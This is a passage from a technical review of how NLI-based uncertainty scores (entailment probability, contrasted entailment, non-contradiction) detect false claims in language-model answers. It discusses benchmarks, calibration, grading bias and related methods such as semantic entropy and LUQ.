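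The responses were also short, averaging 80 to 96 words for the biographies and 132 to 156 for the science and geography answers. Most were too short to test properly whether contrasted entailment recovers support that a classifier misses in a long text.

### Sentences

Bouchard and colleagues also scored whole sentences. In the next table, the first three score columns show the results of comparing each sentence with whole sampled responses. The last three show the results of matched-sentence scoring, which compares it with each sentence in a sample and keeps the highest score.

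| Model and prompts | Whole: entailment | Whole: contrasted | Whole: non-contradiction | Matched: entailment | Matched: contrasted | Matched: non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
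| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| **Science and geography** | | | | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

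With whole responses, the order is the same as for claims, apart from a few ties. All but one of the scores are lower, partly because a sentence with several facts fails if any one of them does. The sentence test also kept subjective sentences, which the claim test dropped.

Leaving out the neutral class hurts more with matched-sentence scoring, where contrasted entailment trails entailment probability by an average of 0.038, compared with 0.021 for whole responses. One would expect this if irrelevant sentences sometimes get a high ratio by chance and taking the maximum then selects them. For GPT-4o's biographies, contrasted entailment fell to 0.52, close to guessing. For both Gemini models' biographies, it was slightly worse than non-contradiction.

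On science and geography, matched-sentence scoring with non-contradiction was no better than guessing. Almost every sampled response has at least one sentence that doesn't contradict the sentence being checked, often because the two are about different things. The highest non-contradiction score is therefore close to 1 whether the sentence being checked is true or false.

Matched sentences are also short enough to compare without an NLI classifier. BERTScore, which pairs up words with similar meanings in the two sentences, did at least as well as entailment probability on every model's biographies, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70. BERTScore does not measure contradiction separately.

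### Can a user read the scores as probabilities?

Contrasted entailment is better calibrated, but only for claims and only for some models. The table below shows the expected calibration error (ECE, where 0 is perfect) of the two best scores and the share of claims or sentences that passed grading. The sentence figures are for comparisons with whole responses.

| Model and prompts | Claims passed | Claims: entailment | Claims: contrasted | Sentences passed | Sentences: entailment | Sentences: contrasted |
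|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 72% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 46% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 46% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 35% | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 53% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 69% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 41% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Science and geography** | | | | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 50% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
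| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 49% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 49% | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 73% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 54% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The result for claims seems to depend on how accurate the model was. In the six settings where more than 70% of claims passed, contrasted entailment had the lower error five times and tied once. In the four where fewer than 70% passed, entailment probability had the lower error every time.

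This is probably because contrasted entailment is never lower than entailment probability for the same pair of texts. When most claims are true but samples often leave them out, entailment probability tends to be too low, so contrasted entailment comes closer to the real share of true claims. When fewer claims are true, contrasted entailment is too high.

Sentences passed much less often than claims, so contrasted entailment overestimates them by much more. Only 35% of the sentences in GPT-4o-mini's biographies passed, and the error was 0.43. If the score was too high in every group of sentences, it must have averaged about 0.78.

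Some of the figures for Llama-4-Maverick look wrong. Bouchard and colleagues list a Brier score of 0.62 for non-contradiction on its biography claims. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a claim's score and its label, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Non-contradiction is never lower than entailment probability, so it is at least as close to 1 on the true claims. Entailment probability has a Brier score of 0.19 on the same biography claims, so the true claims can add at most 0.19 to non-contradiction's Brier score. The false claims are 31% of the total and can add at most 0.31, so the score can't be above about 0.50.

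For this model, the calibration figures for matched-sentence scoring are also almost identical to the claim figures. On its biography sentences, contrasted entailment and entailment probability have identical errors, while for the other four models their errors are far apart. It seems safest to ignore this model's calibration results on biographies, and the pattern for claims holds without them.

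Calibration is also easier to fix than ranking. A user with some labelled claims can map each range of scores to the share of claims in that range that were true. As long as higher scores still map to higher probabilities, the order of the claims and the AUROC stay the same, so the user can recalibrate whichever score ranks best. Contrasted entailment's small advantage matters more to a user without labels, but that user can't check whether the model is accurate enough for the advantage to exist.

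### Could the grading favor entailment probability?

The grading instructions tell the model to answer "No" if a claim contradicts the Wikipedia article or contains information that isn't in it. True but obscure claims that the article leaves out are therefore graded "No". If the samples leave them out too, entailment probability gives them low scores, which match the grade, while contrasted entailment may give them middling scores and so appear less accurate.

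*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this type of problem mathematically. If grading errors are unrelated to a detector's scores, they add noise and can pull its AUROC toward 0.5, but they don't favor any detector. If the errors are correlated with the scores, some detectors look better or worse than they are, and more data doesn't correct this.

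To study answer length, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with four models, four sets of questions and seven ways of grading. Some graders measured word overlap with a reference answer, which made them sensitive to length. With those graders, ranking answers by length did about as well as real uncertainty methods. When a language model did the grading, length ranked last. They therefore recommend language models as graders, and Bouchard and colleagues used one. But the problem with missing facts comes from the grader's instructions, so a better grader that followed them would make the same errors.

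A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let q be the share of claims graded false that are really true but missing from Wikipedia, and suppose that every claim graded true is true. Then

measured AUROC = (1 − q) × A_false + q × A_missing

where A_false is the chance that a claim graded true scores above a claim that is really false, and A_missing is the chance that it scores above a true claim missing from Wikipedia.

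As an invented example, suppose that q is 0.2, that A_false is 0.70 for both scores, and that A_missing is 0.80 for entailment probability and 0.60 for contrasted entailment. The measured AUROCs would then be 0.72 and 0.68, the same as the figures for GPT-4o's biographies, but the whole gap would come from true claims labeled false. With correct labels, entailment probability would lose credit for scoring those claims low. Nobody has measured q, A_false or A_missing for this data.

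Wrong labels can also make entailment probability look worse than it is. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found well-supported true claims among those marked false. Contrasted entailment would score such claims high too, so these errors probably change the gap less.

The checks that Bouchard and colleagues ran on the grades don't settle the question. They had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims from each of four models, and its grades matched those of Gemini-2.5-Flash for 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences. This makes it less likely that Gemini-2.5-Flash favored its own answers. But if GPT-4o followed the same instructions, it would also have marked missing facts as false, and both graders would have made the same errors.

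The science and geography prompts offer a rough test of whether grading bias explains the result. They cover the 100 subjects in each category with the longest Wikipedia articles, so fewer true facts should be missing and the bias should be smaller. The average gap between entailment probability and contrasted entailment was smaller on these prompts, at 0.020 compared with 0.026 for biographies, but every score also did worse on them. As a share of entailment probability's lead over guessing, the gap was about a tenth in both cases. This gives no sign that grading bias explains the result, but the two sets of prompts differ in too many other ways to rule it out.

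A better test would split the claims graded false into those that Wikipedia contradicts and those it doesn't mention, check the second group against other sources, and recalculate the AUROCs. Without this test, grading bias remains a plausible but untested explanation for some of the gap.

### Short answers

Short questions avoid most of this problem, because the reference text is the answer to the question itself. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, compared entailment probability with non-contradiction on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test a model's memory, and on CoQA, which asks about a passage the model can read. They sampled 20 answers to each question and scored each answer by its average similarity to all 20, using the probabilities in both directions. They did not test contrasted entailment as a similarity measure.

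Each cell shows the AUROC for entailment probability first and non-contradiction second.

| Model | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.928 / 0.896 | 0.841 / 0.824 | 0.835 / 0.718 |
| LLaMA | 0.946 / 0.937 | 0.849 / 0.845 | 0.840 / 0.734 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.894 / 0.900 | 0.768 / 0.774 | 0.766 / 0.763 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.805 / 0.809 | 0.694 / 0.706 | 0.678 / 0.693 |

Entailment probability was best by a wide margin for OPT and LLaMA on Natural Questions, where OPT answered only 9% of the questions correctly and LLaMA 24%. For GPT-3.5, non-contradiction was best by a small margin on all three sets.

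Lin and colleagues use a question about why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating to explain the large gaps. The ten answers they print include "There's no cure," "a large flock of birds" and "because they were." Most are poor answers, but they don't contradict each other, so non-contradiction counts them as agreeing. Entailment probability doesn't, because none supports the others. When asked who sang lead with the Stylistics, the model gave ten different names, and both measures showed high uncertainty.

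This is evidence that neutral verdicts can signal error even when the grading doesn't depend on what a Wikipedia article leaves out. But the advantage appeared mainly when the model was usually wrong. Non-contradiction was ahead in exactly the five cases where the model answered more than 62.5% of the questions correctly. These cases all involve LLaMA 2 or GPT-3.5, though, so the cause could be something else about those models.

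The pattern is different for the long answers in the newer comparison. GPT-4o's biography claims were the most accurate, with 79% passing, but entailment probability still beat non-contradiction by 0.09. This may be because two good biographies can include different facts, unlike two good short answers to the same question, which usually have the same meaning. Neutral verdicts would then remain common even when the model is accurate.

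One of the older methods that Lin and colleagues tested uses a cruder form of the ratio. It groups two answers together if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, meaning that contrasted entailment is above 0.5 both times, and then counts the groups. A smoother version of this count based on plain entailment probability had a higher AUROC in all 12 cases. So did one based on non-contradiction, which suggests that the main problem was the yes-or-no grouping, not the missing neutral class.

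### Other classifiers and newer models

Lin and colleagues used the same classifier as Bouchard and colleagues, so we can't tell from these two studies whether the results hold for other classifiers. Bouchard and colleagues warn that a different classifier could change which score does best. The five language models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may leave out or repeat made-up details at different rates.

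Li and colleagues used another classifier, roberta-large-mnli, with four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They tested only the three-class contradiction probability, so their benchmark can't rank the three scores, but it shows that this probability can be a poor signal. On questions about applying mathematical and scientific theorems, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, while a detector that used BERTScore on the same sampled answers reached 0.59 to 0.74.

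*RECOM* (2026) hints at how a third classifier, based on BART, treats texts that have little to do with each other. It compares sentences from five models' answers to open-ended Reddit questions with replies written by people. Between 60% and 76% of the pairs were neutral. Only 1.9% to 3.6% were entailment, but that was still four to seven times the rate in mismatched pairs, where the reply belonged to a different question. Contradiction was much less informative. Its rate was 24% in the mismatched pairs, and for two of the five models it was about the same or lower with the correct replies. These figures measure whether an answer is relevant, not whether it is true.

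The choice of classifier could affect how contrasted entailment behaves. On the mismatched pairs, contradiction verdicts were about 50 times as common as entailment verdicts. If this classifier's small entailment and contradiction probabilities lean the same way when its verdict is neutral, a sample that doesn't address the claim would get a ratio close to 0, and contrasted entailment would behave much like entailment probability. With a classifier that leaned toward entailment on unrelated texts, it would behave more like non-contradiction. A user could check which way a classifier leans by running it on unrelated pairs and averaging the ratio.

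## Does it rank whole answers by accuracy better?

Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment probability, averaged over an answer's claims, ranked biographies by accuracy better than contrasted entailment did for all five models. On science and geography, contrasted entailment beat entailment probability for three of the five models, but non-contradiction beat both for every model.

### Why whole answers are a different test

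A good response-level score is high for answers in which most units are true, but it doesn't have to show which units are false. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a paper on language models' confidence in their reasoning, gives an example of a score that separates two groups without ranking the items within either. A model answers two questions ten times each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. Only one answer to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 for each question separately. If the questions were biographies and the answers were claims, this score would identify the more accurate biography but not the false claims in it.

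The reverse can also happen, because some topics give a model more to choose from than others. Suppose that most answers about a narrow topic give the same facts, while each answer about a broad topic picks different ones. These are invented shares of sampled responses:

| Claim | State it | Leave it out | Contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, narrow topic | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| True, broad topic | 40% | 58% | 2% |
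| False, either topic | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Now suppose that 60% of the claims in the narrow answer are true and 90% of those in the broad one. If the classifier is always certain and correct, and silent samples average 0.5 on contrasted entailment, the response-level scores are:

| Score | Narrow topic, 60% true | Broad topic, 90% true |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment probability | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Contrasted entailment | 0.69 | 0.66 |
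| Non-contradiction | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Only non-contradiction ranks the more accurate answer first. Within each answer, however, entailment probability has the widest gap between the average scores of true and false claims.

An answer's mean entailment probability equals its mean non-contradiction probability minus its mean neutral probability. Subtracting the neutral probability improves the ranking if it is high in answers full of invented details that no other sample repeats, but worsens the ranking if it is high only because the topic is broad. Contrasted entailment subtracts only part of the neutral probability, so it gets part of the benefit or part of the harm.

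### What the older results can't show

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages by GPT-3. People graded every sentence as accurate, partly inaccurate or entirely inaccurate, and each passage's grade was the average of its sentence grades. The NLI variant's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the passage grades. The variant that asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence reached 0.78. That variant counts a sample against the sentence if it says nothing about the claim, but it also uses a much stronger judge, so either difference could explain the higher correlation.

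Only 27% of the sentences were accurate, and 32 passages were completely made up. Such large differences in accuracy make passages easier to rank.

Zhang and colleagues compared LUQ with SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant in 2024. The table shows the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy, where −1 is best.

| Model and prompts | SelfCheckGPT | LUQ |
|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | |
| GPT-4 | −0.531 | −0.604 |
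| GPT-3.5 | −0.651 | −0.713 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.845 | −0.851 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | −0.703 | −0.738 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.756 | −0.776 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.668 | −0.718 |
| **Diseases** | | |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.590 | −0.673 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | −0.651 | −0.705 |

LUQ did better in every row, though by rank correlation SelfCheckGPT was slightly ahead on the biographies by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Tulu-2-70B. Neither result tests the effect of leaving out the neutral class, because both methods leave it out. Zhang and colleagues' appendices don't test it either, since their ablations vary only the temperature and the number of samples, and LUQ-Atomic and LUQ-Pair keep the ratio. Luo and colleagues use the same ratio for their support score, so comparing their method with LUQ wouldn't isolate the effect.

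The high correlations may be largely due to differences in how well known the subjects are. Models generally wrote more accurate biographies of better-known people, and LUQ uncertainty was lower for those biographies. GPT-4 had the weakest correlation, and it also declined about a quarter of the questions about rare subjects and 30% of those about very rare ones. Its remaining answers were mostly accurate and had similar scores, and a strong correlation is harder to find when scores vary so little.

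LUQ-Ensemble partly avoids this problem because it chooses between answers to the same prompt. It chose among biographies written by Tulu-2-70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Vicuna-33B, and its choices had an average accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 47.2% for Tulu-2-70B, the most accurate of the three models. Choosing by SelfCheckGPT's score instead gave 49.3%.

### LUQ as a baseline in IUQ

A newer comparison, in *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), tests a different formula from contrasted entailment. Its Claim Entailment baseline is the share of sampled responses that entail a claim, which makes it a yes-or-no version of entailment probability. Fan, Duan and Xu attribute this baseline to both LUQ and the graph-based work of Jiang and colleagues.

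Across six models, the baseline's AUROC for claims averaged 0.83 on biographies and 0.72 on LongFact questions. For GPT-4o's biographies it was 0.73, close to the 0.72 that Bouchard and colleagues got with entailment probability.

Fan and colleagues' own method also asks the model short, separate questions about each claim and lowers its confidence in the claim when the answers contradict what the model wrote earlier. This raised the averages to 0.86 and 0.74. Fan and colleagues did not test how well LUQ ranks whole answers, the task Zhang and colleagues designed it for, so these results can't be used to judge it at that task.

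### The direct comparison

Bouchard and colleagues compared the three scores on whole answers, using the same responses and classifier as in their claim tests. The table shows the correlation between an answer's mean claim score and the share of its claims that passed grading, where 1 is best.

| Model and prompts | Entailment probability | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
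| **Biographies** | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| **Science and geography** | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
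| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Contrasted entailment never came first. On biographies it was second for every model, and it trailed entailment probability by between 0.02 (Llama-4-Maverick) and 0.18 (GPT-4o-mini). On science and geography it was second for three models and last for both GPT models. Rank correlations gave these same orderings in all ten settings.

The reversal happened because entailment probability got much worse while non-contradiction barely changed. The average correlation for entailment probability fell from 0.67 on biographies to 0.27 on science and geography. For contrasted entailment it fell from 0.58 to 0.29, and for non-contradiction from 0.47 to 0.43.

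Contrasted entailment did come first in two of the tests that scored sentences instead of claims. When Bouchard and colleagues compared each sentence with whole samples, it reached 0.51 on the biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.52 on those by Gemini-2.5-Pro, just ahead of non-contradiction at 0.49 and 0.51. But its rank correlation was lower than that of entailment probability for all five models, so a few extreme answers may account for its lead. On science and geography, non-contradiction again came first for every model.

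In the sentence test, which is the closest to LUQ's original setup, contrasted entailment reached only 0.33 to 0.52 on biographies, well below LUQ's results. The two studies differ in their language models, classifiers, prompts and grading, and in whether they average over the whole pool of responses. The newer biographies also had only about five sentences each, so one sentence could change an answer's measured accuracy by 20 percentage points.

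### Noisy scores or uneven overlap?

Bouchard and colleagues suggest that the change in ranking may partly come from noisier claim scores, whose errors compound when averaged. The claim scores were less accurate on science and geography, but averaging usually reduces noise. These answers had 25 to 32 claims on average, and averaging 28 scores with independent errors would make the typical error about five times smaller.

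Errors build up only when claims in the same answer share them. In an example from Fan and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a biography that described the car designer Rory Byrne as an Irish architect, and all 11 of its claims were false. Three of the five biographies in the pool called him an architect, so the claim about his profession had a support score of 0.60. Averaging more claims from that biography would not remove the mistake they all depend on.

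Noise also doesn't easily explain why non-contradiction held up. That score was the least accurate of the three on individual science and geography claims, so compounding noise should have hurt it at least as much.

A different explanation is that topics vary in how much the samples overlap, as in the example of the narrow and broad topics. Overlap probably tracks accuracy on biographies, because the prompts include obscure people, about whom a model may invent different details each time. But the science and geography questions cover only subjects with long Wikipedia articles, where low overlap may just mean that there is a lot to say.

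The results for other detectors fit this explanation. BERTScore, applied to whole answers, measures how similar the samples are without testing for contradictions. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.54 to 0.67 on biographies but only −0.22 to 0.21 on science and geography. Closeness centrality, a graph-based score that depends on which responses entail which claims, also had a lower correlation on science and geography (0.14 to 0.52) than on biographies (0.57 to 0.74).

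A detector that turns each claim into a question and checks the answers for contradictions still reached 0.37 to 0.61 on science and geography. Every sampled answer has to address the question, so omissions matter less. This can't fully explain its success, because comparing the same answers with BERTScore gave only −0.03 to 0.39.

Overlap doesn't seem to vary more among science and geography answers than among biographies, though. Judging by the margins of error that Bouchard and colleagues report, the ratio of distinct claims across the samples to claims in the original response varied about 1.6 to 3.4 times as much among biographies. The explanation therefore works only if overlap stops tracking accuracy on the science and geography prompts.

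Mean non-contradiction is the sum of mean entailment probability and mean neutral probability. If the neutral part were unrelated to accuracy, entailment probability and non-contradiction would have the same covariance with accuracy, and their correlations could differ only because one score varies more than the other. For Llama-4-Maverick on science and geography, the correlations were 0.09 for entailment probability and 0.38 for non-contradiction, so entailment probability would have to vary about four times as much between answers. That is plausible, since non-contradiction is usually close to 1, but Bouchard and colleagues don't report the spread of either score.

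They also checked each of the four science and geography categories and found little variation in how well the detectors separated true units from false ones. This doesn't rule out uneven overlap, because if every claim about mountains scored 0.2 higher than a similar claim about nerves, the AUROC within each category would stay the same, but the ranking of answers across categories would change.

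### Tests that could tell them apart

One test would apply the separation in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* to answers and claims instead of questions and responses. A researcher would calculate an AUROC for each answer that contains both true and false claims, then average the results. The published AUROCs pool the claims from all 400 science and geography answers, so only about one true-false pair in 400 comes from the same answer. If entailment probability did much better within answers than its pooled AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72, differences between topics would be a likely cause of its poor ranking of whole answers.

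Another test would be to compute response-level scores from random subsets of each answer's claims. If the noise is independent across claims, the correlation with accuracy should keep rising as the subsets grow from 5 to 10 to 20 claims. If the main problem is an error shared by the whole answer, the correlation should level off early.

The most direct test would compare several answers to the same prompt, which holds the topic fixed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) defines such a measure for answers that are either right or wrong. It takes pairs of answers to the same question in which exactly one is correct, and counts how often the correct one has the higher confidence. For biographies, the equivalent would be how often the more accurate of two biographies of the same person has the higher score. If entailment probability did better on this test for science and geography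 but still did worse when ranking answers across prompts, uneven overlap would be the better explanation. The detectors already sample the extra answers, but a researcher would have to grade them, because Zhang and colleagues and Bouchard and colleagues graded only the original responses.

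## What else can be done with neutral verdicts?

A method can give neutral verdicts a fixed credit, use them to decide which answers belong together, count them as a lack of support, or sort neutral sentences into types and treat each type differently. Sorting has produced the largest reported gain, but few experiments change only the treatment of neutral verdicts.

A single rule for neutral verdicts is hard to get right because the neutral class covers several relations. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) lists pairs about unrelated things, pairs where context blocks the inference, and pairs whose hypothesis is more specific than the premise. A sampled response that calls Ingrid Solberg a scientist is neutral toward the claim that she was a botanist, but it makes the claim somewhat more likely. A response that only describes her childhood is also neutral, and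 it provides almost no evidence about the claim.

### Half credit

The simplest alternative counts half of the neutral probability as support, which sets the credit v at one half:

half-credit score = p_e + p_n / 2

Giving neutral verdicts half credit produces a score of 1/2 + (p_e − p_c) / 2, where p_e and p_c are the entailment and contradiction probabilities. This score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, while contrasted entailment depends on their ratio, so small errors affect it much less. The two samples that omit Solberg's lecture in Copenhagen score 0.505 and 0.495, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 on contrasted entailment. But half credit can't recover a weak signal from a long text. If the classifier returns 0.08 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, the half-credit score is 0.53 and contrasted entailment is 0.80.

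Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, derive the half credit for neutral verdicts from geometry. They treat each answer as an arrow of length 1/2. Arrows coincide for answers with the same meaning, point in opposite directions for contradictory answers, and are at right angles for unrelated answers. The distances between their tips are 0, 1 and about 0.71, respectively. Similarity is 1 minus the squared distance, which gives 1 for the same meaning, 0 for a contradiction and 1/2 for unrelated answers. Weighting these values by the classifier's probabilities and adding them gives the half-credit formula. The result depends on squaring the distance, since 1 minus the plain distance would give unrelated answers only 0.29. It also assumes that neutral means unrelated, which is often wrong.

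An answer's semantic density is its average similarity to the sampled answers, with more weight on those the model was more likely to write. Qiu and Miikkulainen tested it on short questions with seven models and four datasets, and it had the best AUROC in 26 of 28 cases. They didn't try giving neutral verdicts a different amount of credit, so the result may be due more to the weighting by probability than to the credit for neutral.

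Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, use the same credits but assign them by the most probable class, so a neutral verdict counts as exactly 0.5 whether its probability is 0.40 or 0.99. For each pair of answers, they add the credits for the two directions and use the sum, from 0 to 2, as the strength of the link between those answers in a graph. A matrix called the heat kernel describes how easily something could spread along the links in a time t. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of that matrix, −Σ λ log λ, where the λ are its eigenvalues after scaling to a sum of 1.

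Half credit for a pair doesn't mean half the uncertainty at the end. With ten answers, the formula gives these values:

| Relation between every pair | t = 0.3 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Neutral both ways | 1.30 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction both ways | 2.30 | 2.30 |

At t = 1, ten answers that are all neutral toward each other look as certain as ten that agree. The effect of a neutral verdict therefore depends on t as well as on the credit. Nikitin and colleagues choose t partly to avoid settings where the entropy collapses like this. Their method beat semantic entropy in most of 60 tests on short answers, and the version that used whole verdicts did better overall than one that used the classifier's probabilities. They don't report tests with a credit other than one half.

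For short answers, Zhao and colleagues also use the half-credit formula for the links between answers, then divide each link by the total strength of the links leaving the same answer. If ten answers are all neutral toward each other, each link becomes 1/9, the same as if they all agreed. This hides how weak the links were, much as contrasted entailment hides how little probability is on entailment and contradiction.

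### Strict and relaxed grouping

Semantic entropy needs a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers mean the same thing. The usual rule is strict mutual entailment, which groups two answers only if each entails the other. A relaxed rule also groups them if one direction is entailment and the other is neutral. The rule that Lin and colleagues tested compares only entailment and contradiction, so it can group two answers even if both verdicts are neutral.

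| Verdicts in the two directions | Strict | Relaxed | Neutral removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | together | together | together |
| Entailment, neutral | apart | together | depends on the smaller probabilities |
| Neutral, neutral | apart | apart | depends on the smaller probabilities |
| At least one contradiction | apart | apart | apart |

The strict rule treats a less specific answer like a wrong one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, two models are asked where Albert Einstein was born. The first model's answers are "Ulm, Germany," "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" and "Germany," which are all true. The second's are "Ulm, Germany," "Bern, Switzerland" and "Vienna, Austria." Strict grouping puts each model's answers into three groups, and semantic entropy is 1.39 bits for the first model and 1.34 for the second, so the first looks slightly less certain even though its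 answers don't contradict each other.

The relaxed rule could put all of the first model's answers in one group, which would reduce its entropy to zero. But it can also group answers that contradict each other. This can happen when software compares each new answer only with the first member of a group. If that member is "Germany," then "Ulm, Germany" and "Munich, Germany" both join the group, because both entail "Germany." The result then depends on the order of the answers.

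Neither rule is much use for whole biographies. Each biography usually includes something that the others leave out, so one rarely entails another and nearly every biography forms its own group. With ten biographies, the entropy would be close to its maximum of 3.3 bits whether or not the biographies were accurate.

A method can also keep the two directions of entailment separate. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2024) links each answer to every other, weighted by the probability that the first entails the second. "Ulm, Germany" then has a strong link to "Germany" but only a weak one back. A neutral verdict adds nothing to a link, but the method also adds a measure of shared words, so two answers judged neutral to each other are still linked somewhat if their wording is similar.

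Da and colleagues also try to prevent neutral verdicts by rewriting the answers. In their example, the question is how many students became heroes. One answer is "Three students became heroes," and another lists three names. The answers agree, but their measured similarity is close to zero. They have a language model use the context to spell out what each answer implies, so that both state the number and the names. This could help when a sample implies a claim without stating it, but the rewriting model might add a fact that the answer didn't imply.

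### Evidence theory

Evidence theory lets a method assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) presents the main detector based on this theory. The detector uses sets for vague answers and for answers that the model could have given but that aren't in the sample. It doesn't use them for neutral verdicts, though they seem well suited to that. It records only whether one answer entails another, so neutral and contradiction count alike.

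In their example, the question is whose coronation William Walton's march *Crown Imperial* was written for. The sampled answers are "George VI," with a probability of 0.5, and "Queen Elizabeth II," "Queen Elizabeth" and "Edward VIII," with 0.1 each. "Queen Elizabeth II" entails "Queen Elizabeth" but not the reverse, so "Queen Elizabeth" becomes a set containing Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The remaining 0.2, for answers outside the sample, goes to the set of all possibilities.

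The method then divides each set's probability equally among its members. The five possibilities are George VI, Elizabeth II, another Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else. Elizabeth II gets 0.1 from the exact answer, 0.05 from the vague one and 0.04 from the set of all possibilities, for a total of 0.19. The entropy over the five possibilities is 1.83 bits. If every sampled answer were half as probable, 0.6 would go to the set of all possibilities and the entropy would rise to 2.20 bits.

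Semantic entropy would be the same in both cases because it rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers to sum to 1. Contrasted entailment discards the size of p_n in the same way.

In 40 tests on short answers, the method of Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues beat each of seven alternatives significantly more often than it lost. It needs the model's token probabilities, and it doesn't suit long answers. Any exact 200-word biography has a probability close to zero, so the method would assign nearly all the probability to the set of all possibilities.

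A claim checker could apply evidence theory to the classifier's output, although Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues don't do so. It would assign p_e to "supported," p_c to "contradicted" and p_n to the set containing both. The *belief* in a possibility is the probability assigned to it alone, and its *plausibility* is the total probability of every set that includes it. The belief in "supported" is therefore p_e, and its plausibility is p_e + p_n, which equals non-contradiction. Dividing p_n equally between the two possibilities gives half credit, while discarding it and rescaling p_e and p_c gives contrasted entailment.

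A checker could report belief and plausibility as a range. For Solberg's death year and the sample that doesn't mention it, the range would be 0.11 to 0.96, which is wide because the sample contains little evidence about the claim. A sample that clearly supports the claim might give a range of 0.90 to 0.98. But a filter that must keep or delete the claim would still have to choose a point in the range.

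### Asking a language model yes or no

When a language model does the judging, the wording of the question determines how silent samples count. When Zhao and colleagues ask whether a response supports the claim, a silent sample gets a "no", which counts against the claim. A silent sample would also get a "no" to the question "Does the context contradict the claim?", but that "no" would count in the claim's favor, as with non-contradiction.

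Asking both questions would recover the neutral class, since a sample that doesn't address the claim should get two "no" answers. This would double the number of calls to the judge, although Zhao and colleagues ran theirs in parallel and report about two seconds per query.

A single question can also offer three labels, as in the semantic entropy prompt reproduced in *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy* (jschrier, 2024), which asks the judge to reply with "Entailment, Contradiction, or Neutral." Strict grouping then checks only for entailment, so it treats neutral and contradiction the same. To compute contrasted entailment, a checker would also need probabilities for the labels, because with single-word verdicts every neutral sample gives 0/0. The checker could instead drop those samples and use the pooled ratio, which is the number of "entailment" verdicts divided by the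 total number of "entailment" and "contradiction" verdicts.

### Sorting neutral sentences

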